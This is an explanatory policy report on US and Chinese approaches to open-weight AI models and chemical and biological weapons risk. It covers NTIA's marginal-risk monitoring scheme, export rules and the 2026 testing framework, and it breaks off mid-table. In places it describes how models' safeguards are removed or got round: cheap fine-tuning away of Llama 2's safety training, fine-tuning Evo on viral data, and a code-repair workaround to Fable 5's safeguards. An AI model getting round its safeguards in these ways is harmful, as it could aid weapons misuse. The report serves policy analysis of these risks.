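# US and Chinese policy on open-weight AI models and the risk of chemical and biological weapons

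## What open-weight models are and why weapons policy is concerned with them

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading AI models, and both governments have had to decide how freely developers may publish the most capable ones. Much of the debate concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The fear is that a capable model could help someone without scientific training make such a weapon, and that the model's developer could do little about it after publishing the model. Open release also has benefits, including cheaper access, independent research and local control over sensitive data.

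### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers that govern those calculations. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them as the model processes enormous quantities of text, so the finished weights contain whatever the model has learned, including chemistry and biology. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by more than 100 independent experts. Copying its weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who has them can train the model further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning, for a small fraction of the original cost.

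A closed model stays under its developer's control. Some are available only inside a company, others through a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. A few providers let customers fine-tune a model through the API, but the weights stay on the provider's servers.

A fully open release of a model includes the training data and code along with the weights, and places no restrictions on use. Most developers publish much less. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that outsiders cannot rebuild a model from its weights alone, so the label "open source" overstates how transparent open-weight releases are. The missing parts matter little for misuse, however, because the weights are what a person needs to run and alter the model. Licence terms are also a weak barrier to misuse. The paper notes that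 Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's Llama models even though the licence prohibited military use.

Chinese policy documents use the term *kaiyuan*, "open source", for all of this and also for shared tools and developer communities. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), published by the Communist Party newspaper's website, People's Daily Online, explains that for AI models the term mainly refers to open weights.

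### What a developer gives up on publication

When someone asks a closed model for help with a nerve agent, the request goes to the provider's servers, where the provider has several chances to stop it. A filter can block the question before it reaches the model. The model may refuse because its developer trained it to. Another filter can check the answer before the user sees it. The provider can also log the exchange, which helps it notice a user who splits a forbidden question into several harmless-looking ones, and it can close that user's account. If researchers find a way around these safeguards, the provider can fix the system for all users at once or withdraw the model.

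With an open-weight model, a user downloads the file and runs it on their own computer or a rented one, so their requests never reach the developer. The filters that ran on the developer's servers are absent unless the user installs some, and without logs or accounts the developer cannot detect misuse or ban anyone. The only remaining safeguard is the model's trained tendency to refuse, which is stored in weights the user can change. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a study of open models in 2024. Its *Public Safety* chapter cites an early experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while preserving the model's performance.

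A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to recall them. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can delete a file, which will stop many casual users, but it cannot delete the copies that people have already made. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. NTIA's *Background* notes that BitTorrent's designers built it so that no single party could control it. A developer can publish a corrected version of a model, but cannot make anyone switch to it.

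The difference between open and closed models is a matter of degree, for two reasons. First, users still extract harmful answers from closed models by rewording requests, and some have removed safeguards by fine-tuning through an API. Second, the largest open models are hard to run. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. A user would probably have to rent machines from a cloud company, and NTIA suggests that legal tools such as takedown requests work better against models that depend on commercial data centres. Smaller models can be run without those data centres, so this advantage doesn't apply to them.

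### Non-experts, uplift and marginal risk

The standard American definition of the weapons concern comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly capable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its leading example, which NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) reproduces, is a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The definition included models that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and safeguards did not exempt a model. Both provisions matter for open-weight models because users can modify them cheaply and remove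 their safeguards.

A non-expert, or novice, has little prior knowledge of the relevant science. A model might mostly save time for people who already have the training, which is a different and perhaps smaller danger than helping novices. Researchers call the improvement in a person's performance from using a model "uplift". To measure it, they give one group a task with the model and another group the same task without it, but usually with internet access, and compare the results. Weapons treaties and national security laws limit what researchers can test, so they often substitute harmless procedures such as growing low-risk bacteria, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains.

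Uplift concerns AI assistance in general, but the decision to publish weights depends on marginal risk, the danger that publication adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, the internet and other tools. In an invented example, 1,000 untrained people attempt the same dangerous task, and 10 would succeed using the internet and textbooks. If they also had closed models, whose filters sometimes fail, 14 would succeed. If a developer then published the weights of a capable model, 17 would. The total risk is 17 successes, 7 of them due to AI, but the marginal risk of publication is 3. A study that compared users of the open model with people who had only the internet would find a gap closer to 7 than 3, and would therefore overstate the effect of the release.

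NTIA applies an even stricter test. It counts a risk as marginal only if the risk from public weights is greater than the risk from closed weights, from search engines and less capable AI models, and from weights already in circulation. Under the last condition, a second open model that raises the successes in the example from 17 to 18 has a marginal risk of only 1. Ten such releases would raise the total to 27, though none would look alarming on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this accumulation, and NTIA cautions that the presence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another.

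### Why biological and chemical weapons dominate the concern

The four kinds of CBRN weapon present very different obstacles. A nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which take a large industrial effort to produce. Governments guard existing stocks, and advice from a model cannot replace the material. A radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive matter without a nuclear explosion, needs a strong radioactive source, and regulators license those.

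Biological and chemical weapons depend less on a single scarce substance than nuclear weapons do. Pathogens occur in nature and reproduce, and many of the chemicals relevant to toxic agents have ordinary industrial uses. These materials are also subject to controls, but an attacker's main obstacle may be a lack of knowledge or practised skill. Laboratory work relies heavily on tacit knowledge, which people normally acquire at the bench and rarely write down. Language models can supply some of it by explaining procedures and diagnosing failures, which is why policymakers concerned with AI and weapons pay them so much attention.

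How much this help matters depends on how much a lack of knowledge limits people trying to make these weapons. NTIA argued that design information may not be the highest barrier, since producing the agent still takes equipment and expertise. Other specialists make the same point about regulated materials and complicated procedures. If they are right, most novices could still fail to make a weapon even with a model that answers every question correctly. Evidence on chemical weapons is also more limited, because researchers have tested models on them less than on biological ones.

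Biological design tools, which are models trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences, raise a related concern. Language models mainly gather and explain existing knowledge, while design tools may generate something new. Most of these tools are open-weight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and general-purpose models can increasingly operate them for users who could not do so alone.

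### The documents and their legal force

The documents that set out American and Chinese positions on these questions vary greatly in how binding they are. The table ranks the main types within each country from most to least binding.

| Country | Type of document | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Export rule | Binds companies and individuals; violations can bring fines or prison |
| United States | Executive order | Binds federal agencies; reaches companies only through powers that the Constitution or Congress gives the president |
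| United States | Agency report | None; it offers findings and recommendations |
| United States | Voluntary framework | None by itself; companies choose whether to follow it |
| China | Export catalogue | Binds exporters once ministries adopt it; a draft binds nobody |
| China | Government plan | Directs ministries and local governments; rarely sets duties for companies |
| China | Leader's speech | No direct legal force, but officials treat it as guidance on priorities |
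| China | Technical framework | Non-binding guidance for developers and users |
| China | Scholars' draft law | None; it is a proposal from academics |

A president can quickly rescind an executive order, as Trump did with Order 14110 in January 2025. When Özcan and colleagues surveyed American policy that July, they found no enforceable framework specifically for open-weight models, only voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In a study that came out of the same order, the NTIA advised the government to monitor open models and prepare to act, but the agency could not restrict anything by publishing it.

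In China, the gap between legal force and political influence is wider. A speech by the country's leader has no legal force, but ministries may rewrite their programmes to match it. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of 2025 sets out risks and countermeasures in detail, but it is only guidance. The Interim Measures of 2023 are binding on public AI services and cover both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say these rules mostly concern content control, intellectual property and users' rights. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on large models, which would add a different kind of obligation but have no force until the government adopts them.

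### Who publishes the leading open models

By the end of 2026, most of the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. In October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, as the best of them, though its weights were not yet out. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led among models already available to download. Moonshot released the Kimi weights in early November. The Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026) reported in *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* that the model ranked first among open-weight models, and thirteenth among all models, based on more than 17,500 real user sessions. The best closed models remained ahead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put their lead at about three months, and at nearly six over Amazon's open model Ergo.

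Chinese dominance was already visible a year earlier. In December 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counted 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories that outranked the best American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on a leaderboard based on users' votes. The paper warns that developers can game such leaderboards, but other rankings also put Chinese models ahead. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) also starts from China's lead, and argues that the United States should build better open models of its own.

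Download figures suggest that use has followed. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. In July 2026, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) put the figure at 41 per cent for the past year. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, used Hugging Face data to report that Alibaba's Qwen family passed 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Xinhua and the Global Times, which published Zhang's article, are state media with an obvious interest in the story, although both attribute these numbers to Hugging Face, an American platform. Downloads are also a crude measure of use, since one user may download a file many times and another may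 serve thousands of people from a single copy.

A US rule on publishing weights would apply first to American developers, while Chinese law governs releases by Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

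## The US position that evidence of danger should trigger restrictions

Between 2023 and early 2025, the Biden administration held that developers should stay free to publish model weights unless evidence showed that a class of models was dangerous enough to justify limits. It set out this position in three documents. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 described the danger and commissioned a study of open models. NTIA's study, published in July 2024, proposed a system for detecting the danger early. An export rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open ones.

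### Executive Order 14110

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model depended largely on what a model could do. The official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gives three examples of dangerous abilities: helping non-experts with CBRN weapons, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The CBRN clause covers more than weapon design, so a model could meet the definition through practical help alone. However, the clause applies only if the model lowers the barrier for non-experts "substantially", and the order gives no measure of this. It also leaves "non-expert" undefined, so it is unclear whether a chemistry undergraduate would count.

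The order used training compute as a simpler test of whether companies had to report to the government. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would reach the general threshold in about 11.6 days and the biological threshold in about 17 minutes. Real training is slower, but the biological threshold was low enough to cover fairly small specialised models.

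The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers had to describe their training plans, who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. Until the government issued testing guidance, this covered any tests a company had chosen to run, including tests of whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop biological weapons. The duty gave officials information, but it did not stop a company from publishing a model that had done badly in the tests.

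Other parts of the order dealt with CBRN weapons more directly. The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make them and to recommend ways of overseeing the training, deployment, publication or use of risky models. The Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The order also called for standards for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen purchases, and it told agencies that fund life-science research to require recipients to buy from companies that do so. Screening would make an attack harder whichever model the attacker used.

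The order left policy on open weights undecided. It acknowledged that making weights widely available could greatly help innovation but could also endanger security, for example because people could strip out a model's safeguards. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and send the president a report with policy recommendations, and the department assigned the work to NTIA.

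### How NTIA judged the evidence

NTIA received 332 comments. Most commenters who addressed the method, including Meta, Microsoft and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, agreed that the agency should look at marginal risk. NTIA said it used this test to avoid stricter rules for open models than for other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. In practice, the test also required anyone who wanted a restriction to show that a future release would carry marginal risk.

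It is hard to show that a model is dangerous before its release. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, and their results give only a baseline for judging the next one. NTIA acknowledged that the evidence to justify a restriction might come only after developers had released a model with the dangerous ability.

NTIA saw two ways open weights might increase CBRN risk. They give access to people who could neither build an advanced model nor get around a closed model's safeguards, and they let altered versions spread, along with instructions for misuse, without the developer's knowledge. But NTIA judged, on the evidence of mid-2024, that neither had yet made a difference. It wrote that "no current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" on CBRN tasks compared with information on the internet.

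This strong statement had little support. Its note cites no study confirming it and instead offers AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, as a possible counterexample. Elsewhere in the discussion, NTIA relied repeatedly on one exercise by the research organisation RAND, published in January 2024, and conceded that earlier evaluations might not cover all the available open models. The Johns Hopkins centre had told the agency that the few small studies so far had not tested models deliberately trained on relevant material such as virology papers.

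NTIA's 2024 finding covered only models that existed at the time. It warned that future models could pose a risk if developers trained them on confidential or carefully selected CBRN data, or if they became much better at multi-step reasoning. Both open and closed models have since become much better at reasoning, so the 2024 finding is not enough to judge whether 2026 models pose a risk.

Evo, an open biological design tool trained on genetic sequences, came out in early 2024. According to the Johns Hopkins comment, someone fine-tuned it less than a month later on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The centre did not allege any harm, but concluded that others can add a dangerous ability to an open model after its developer has left it out. NTIA agreed that capable design tools of any size belonged in the discussion, although most were too small to meet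 the order's definition.

NTIA weighed these possible harms against benefits that were already visible. Open weights let universities, small companies and individuals work with advanced models that they could not afford to train, which reduces a few large developers' control of the market. Hospitals and banks can run a model without sending confidential data to anyone. Outside researchers can study how a model works and test the developer's safety claims. For example, researchers had used Meta's Llama 2 to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Firms can also adapt open models to detect attacks on their networks.

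There were foreign policy arguments both for and against restricting open weights. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* warned that "countries of concern" could build on American open weights to save money, get around US controls on advanced chips, or develop a specialised model for CBRN weapons. But if foreign developers adopted American open models, the United States would gain influence over how the world used AI. Both arguments assumed that American developers led in open models. That was reasonable in 2024, but Chinese developers have since taken the lead.

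### The options NTIA considered

NTIA's *Policy Approaches* compares three courses of action. The government could restrict the publication of weights, monitor the risks and prepare to respond, or accept and perhaps promote openness.

A restriction could be a ban on publishing certain models, an export control, a licence or a staged release, in which the developer widens access only as it checks for harm. NTIA accepted that limits on models trained on biological data might make it harder for an attacker to develop biological weapons. But restrictions would slow research, including safety research, and could drive investment and skilled people to countries with looser rules. US restrictions would not remove the danger if other countries kept publishing comparable weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech, as some courts have held for software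 code. Others disputed this, and NTIA left the question open.

NTIA objected to a hands-off policy mainly because the government would learn too little about new dangers and be less able to respond. Subsidies or purchasing rules that favoured open models might make the risks worse. NTIA noted that without any limits on sharing, a model that created new biological threats would be available to everyone from foreign governments to "amateur technologists".

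NTIA chose monitoring, which would keep the benefits of openness while the government built up the staff and knowledge to act later. But it expected monitoring to need significant public investment and to burden companies, especially small ones. It also warned that a badly run programme could spend money without reducing the risk much.

### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA's *Recommendations* sets out the monitoring scheme in three steps. The government would first collect evidence through audits, its own research and support for outside researchers. Officials would then check the evidence against a file kept for each risk, which would list one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator and possible responses. If an indicator crossed its threshold, they would consider restricting access to models or taking other measures, such as controls on physical materials.

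The scheme relied on leading indicators, which are early signs of abilities that open models do not yet have. The most important indicator was what closed models could do. NTIA expected open models to match them within months or years, and it called this delay the "policymaking runway". If testers found that a new closed model gave novices dangerous help, the government would have that long to decide whether to let developers publish an open equivalent, because no one could remove the ability from circulation after publication.

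Commenters disagreed about how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, argued that the delay was shrinking. By its count, an open model had taken about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, but only about eight months to rival GPT-3.5. Meta thought no general estimate was possible. By late 2026, Raschka estimated the best closed models' lead at about three months.

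The scheme also needed expertise that the government did not have. NTIA acknowledged that the United States lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks from these models, and much of its advice was to build that capacity. Until that capacity existed, an indicator could cross its threshold without anyone noticing.

### What evidence would have counted

NTIA said the government should consider intervening once risks had passed their thresholds, "such that the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefit". Limits on weights in particular would need "significant evidence of risk". For CBRN weapons, its discussion suggests that tests would have to show that a model helped people more than the internet did, and that open weights added to what they could get from closed models. It also suggests that specialists would then have to judge whether the help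 was enough to overcome the practical obstacles of materials, equipment and skill.

NTIA came closest to setting a threshold in an appendix example about the risk that models let more people make a weapon. Evaluators would first red-team the leading open and closed models. Specialists would consider how much extra help a model gave, what equipment the task needed and whether the model could suggest materials that were easier to obtain. They would then assess how much training a person needed to make the weapon with the model's help and how hard the materials were to get. NTIA combined the answers on training and materials in a grid of possible responses.

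| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Materials |
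| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | No action |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Weights | Weights | No action | No action |

In the table, "weights" means restricting open weights and access to closed models for specific classes of model, "materials" means restricting physical materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models with sensitive data. All the degrees are in a relevant specialism.

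Restricting models is an option in 11 of the 16 cells, including all eight for people with a bachelor's degree or less. It is never an option when only someone with a doctorate could succeed, which fits the order's concern with non-experts. It is the only option in just two cells, and in both the law already regulates the materials heavily, so further regulation of them would presumably achieve little.

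The grid could have become a working trigger, since a finding that hobbyists could make a particular weapon with a model's help would put that weapon in a definite column. But it set no threshold for how many hobbyists would have to succeed or how often, and included no method for evaluators to establish this without letting anyone make a weapon. It also didn't record how much the model helped, although NTIA wanted specialists to consider this, so someone who could have managed with a textbook would land in the same cell as someone who depended on the model at every step.

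NTIA presented the grid in its *Appendix* as an illustration of how decisions might work, not as policy, and said it was not suggesting specific thresholds. Specialists would have to set those, and NTIA deferred to the agencies already monitoring such risks. Its study therefore contains a method for setting thresholds but no usable threshold.

### The AI Diffusion rule

Six months later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, created the first such control on model weights, under classification number 4E091. The control was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, which dealt mainly with advanced chips. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office.

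The rule applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the executive order. Exporters needed a licence to send the weights of these models to any country. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries were exempt, so long as the weights did not go to a country under an arms embargo.

BIS justified the control partly by arguing that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could give non-experts protocols and troubleshooting advice that would let them produce weapons cheaply. It cited assessments by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop.

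An older principle of export law, the published exclusion, kept open models out of the control. Under it, the government does not control technology that is already public. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the rule's statement that 4E091 does not cover the weights of any "published" model. A model counts as published if the public can obtain it with no restrictions on sharing it further.

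*Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes another provision, which exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, even if their training had used more than 10²⁶ operations. The exemption follows from marginal-risk reasoning, because guarding a closed model achieves little if anyone can download a stronger one. It also made the scope of the control depend on what developers chose to publish. Suppose three closed models above the compute threshold score 60, 75 and 90 on some measure of ability, and the best open model scores 70. The two stronger closed models would need a licence. If a developer then published an open model that scored 80, only the one that scores 90 would. A Chinese release would presumably have the same effect as an American one.

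BIS also said that it did not restrict open weights because the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish them without a licence "currently outweigh the risks", in a passage quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*. NTIA had found the evidence insufficient to decide either way, so BIS went further by judging in favour of openness, although the word "currently" left room to change that judgment.

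The exemption fits poorly with the concern about non-experts. BIS worried most about theft or diversion of advanced models to hostile countries, and requiring a licence to export closed weights addresses that problem directly. A novice who wanted help with a chemical weapon would be more likely to download a public model than to steal a closed one. BIS exempted public models because it judged the benefits of publication worth the risk.

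### What the new administration revoked and what survived

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This removed the reporting duty's basis in the order. The change mattered for the monitoring scheme because NTIA had named these company reports as an important step towards better evidence. NTIA's study remained available, but the new administration soon began promoting open models.

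On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the Diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. The announcement did not itself rescind the rule, because cancelling a regulation takes another regulation, although news reports and the department's own headline called it a rescission. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule that would have rescinded parts of the Diffusion framework. It withdrew the text about two weeks later, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026).

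Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to examine the announcement. In its decision of 12 May 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, GAO found that the Diffusion rule remained legally in effect because Commerce had not completed the steps needed to rescind it. It also found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that companies had to weigh for themselves the risk of ignoring a regulation that was legally in effect but not enforced.

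In May 2026, control number 4E091 was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, but officials had instructions not to enforce it. This made little difference for open weights, because even full enforcement of the rule would not have stopped developers from publishing them.

### The problem of a trigger with no number

*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that exemptions made the control on model weights largely symbolic. A similar objection applies to the wider approach of waiting for evidence of danger. If no agency says in advance what evidence would justify a restriction, officials can find every new result insufficient, and opponents can always ask for another study. NTIA's standard required that risks "substantially" outweigh benefits, but it offered no common scale for comparing, say, a small increase in the chance of a chemical attack with cheaper research at thousands of laboratories.

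The marginal-risk test makes delay more likely, because each release in a series might add too little danger to cross a threshold, even if the total danger is large. Restrictions triggered by harm from an open model also come too late to control that model.

NTIA had good reasons not to set a numerical threshold in 2024. Measures of size go out of date quickly. The order's definition required tens of billions of parameters, but within six months Meta had released an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests. Evo had about 7 billion parameters, and some biological design tools had hundreds of millions. As training becomes cheaper, a fixed compute threshold may also come to cover so many developers that the government cannot enforce it. NTIA also argued that an early ban would cut off the research needed to decide whether a ban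 was justified, since much of that research depends on open weights.

These arguments are strong against limits based on parameters or compute, but weaker against a threshold based on what people can do with a model. Officials could have said, for example, that they would consider restrictions if novices using a model completed a set of harmless laboratory tasks at twice the rate of novices with only the internet. Better algorithms would not make such a threshold obsolete, because it depends directly on the result. It would still be somewhat arbitrary, and success at harmless tasks is an imperfect guide to success with a weapon. But developers and the public would know what finding would change the policy, and researchers would know what to test.

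Even a clear threshold would work only if the government could respond before open models caught up with closed ones. BIS spent about a year consulting other agencies before it issued the Diffusion rule, and a year after Commerce announced the rescission, the rule was still in the regulations. If open models trail closed ones by only three months, officials would have to test a new closed model, agree on what the results meant and restrict open equivalents within those three months. They could do so only if they had settled the threshold and drafted the restriction beforehand.

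## The US case for promoting open models and exempting them from review

The second Trump administration agreed with NTIA about the benefits of open models but did not adopt the agency's plan to monitor them. From July 2025 it encouraged American developers to publish weights, and in August 2026 it left open models out of its scheme for testing powerful AI before release. Its main reasons are economic growth and competition with China. Its policy also covers CBRN weapons, but in separate passages that put no conditions on publishing weights.

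### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July 2025, lists recommendations for federal agencies. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, classes it as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector.

The passage on open models lists three benefits that NTIA had also listed: flexibility for start-ups, use on sensitive data, and academic research. It also argues that open models could become global standards in business and research, so the administration wanted leading ones "founded on American values". Unlike NTIA, it does not weigh the benefits against any dangers. It leaves the decision whether to release a model openly "fundamentally up to the developer".

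Several of the recommended actions concern computing power. Getting a lot of it often requires a long contract with a large cloud provider, which many start-ups and most academics cannot afford. The White House wanted a financial market in which they could buy computing time immediately or in advance, as traders do with commodities. It also wanted to expand a pilot programme that gives researchers access to private companies' computers, models and data. It assigned NTIA, which had designed the monitoring scheme, to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

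### Weapons risk in the same plan

A later part of the plan warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of CBRN weapons and explosives. The White House assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to evaluate these risks in partnership with developers. It reasoned that American models were "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries would soon have. NTIA had similarly used closed models as an early warning about open ones, but it was concerned about amateurs who could download a model as well as the rival states that concerned the White House.

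The plan does not specify what should happen if these evaluations find that a model is dangerous. If CAISI found that an unreleased open model gave novices substantial help with a pathogen, the developer would still decide under the plan whether to publish it.

The biosecurity passage acknowledges that AI could help malicious people synthesise harmful pathogens, and proposes to stop them at a different stage, when they order genetic material. Institutions with federal research funding would have to use DNA suppliers that screen both sequences and customers, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on the institutions' assurances. Suppliers would also share data so that a customer rejected by one could not simply order from another.

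Screening, which does not depend on the model used, is the plan's most practical protection against a novice with an open model. However, it does not address chemical weapons. A separate executive order gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the existing screening framework, but in July 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) could not determine whether the office had done so.

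The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* welcomed both the screening and the evaluations. It added that language models and specialised biological models pose different risks. A test designed for one may therefore miss the dangers of the other.

### The June order on early access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order is mostly about cybersecurity. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme that would let the government examine the most capable models early.

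Under the order, officials develop classified benchmarks of a model's cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for that decision while the model is still in development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Early access is meant to help those partners secure critical infrastructure. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the draft and the order by the lobbying firm BGR.

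The order mentions neither CBRN weapons nor open weights. It also rules out reading the scheme as authority for mandatory licensing of the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. Its cyber test is a much narrower trigger than the 2023 definition, whose first example was help for non-experts with CBRN weapons. A model that coached novices well in virology but was mediocre at hacking would have met the old definition but not the new one. The general-purpose models that are best at hacking may well also be among the best at biology, so the cyber test could catch some dangerous models by accident. It would be unlikely to catch a specialised biological design tool.

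CAISI also has no decision-making role in the new scheme, although the Action Plan had put it in charge of CBRN evaluation. The order only requires the agencies designing the scheme to consult the Commerce Department, through CAISI's parent institute.

### The June order against two Anthropic models

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer.

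Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The government did not publish it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* described the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind. Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Government adopted export control directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

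The concern was again cybersecurity. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published the evidence outsiders would need to test it.

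Both sides of the debate over open weights can cite this episode. Anthropic conceded that probably no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to such workarounds, which supports the view that closed models are not reliably safe either. But a developer that publishes weights gives up three safeguards that Anthropic had: monitoring use, keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate attacks, and being able to withdraw both models when ordered to.

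### The August framework

The administration finished its testing framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The Protect Democracy Project sued for the records. The government withheld all 60 pages it found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

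Most of what the public knows about the policy comes from people who spoke to reporters after officials met AI companies on 4 August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, described a scheme in which developers would voluntarily submit closed American models with state-of-the-art cybersecurity and hacking abilities for testing before release. Developers of open-weight models, including Nvidia, would be exempt. Three people familiar with the policy separately described the exemption to Politico (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*).

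The scheme probably applies to very few companies. Ramkumar's sources expected it to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but possibly not Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX. The sources also warned that companies and officials could disagree about what "state-of-the-art" means.

According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), open-weight models that are exempt at first might have to undergo review later if they achieve a breakthrough in capability. This is weak evidence, because Xinhua was relaying American press reports and did not explain what would count as a breakthrough, and Dahlkamp and colleagues mention no such condition. A review after publication would also come too late to withhold the model.

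| Type of model | Position under the August framework, as reported |
|---|---|
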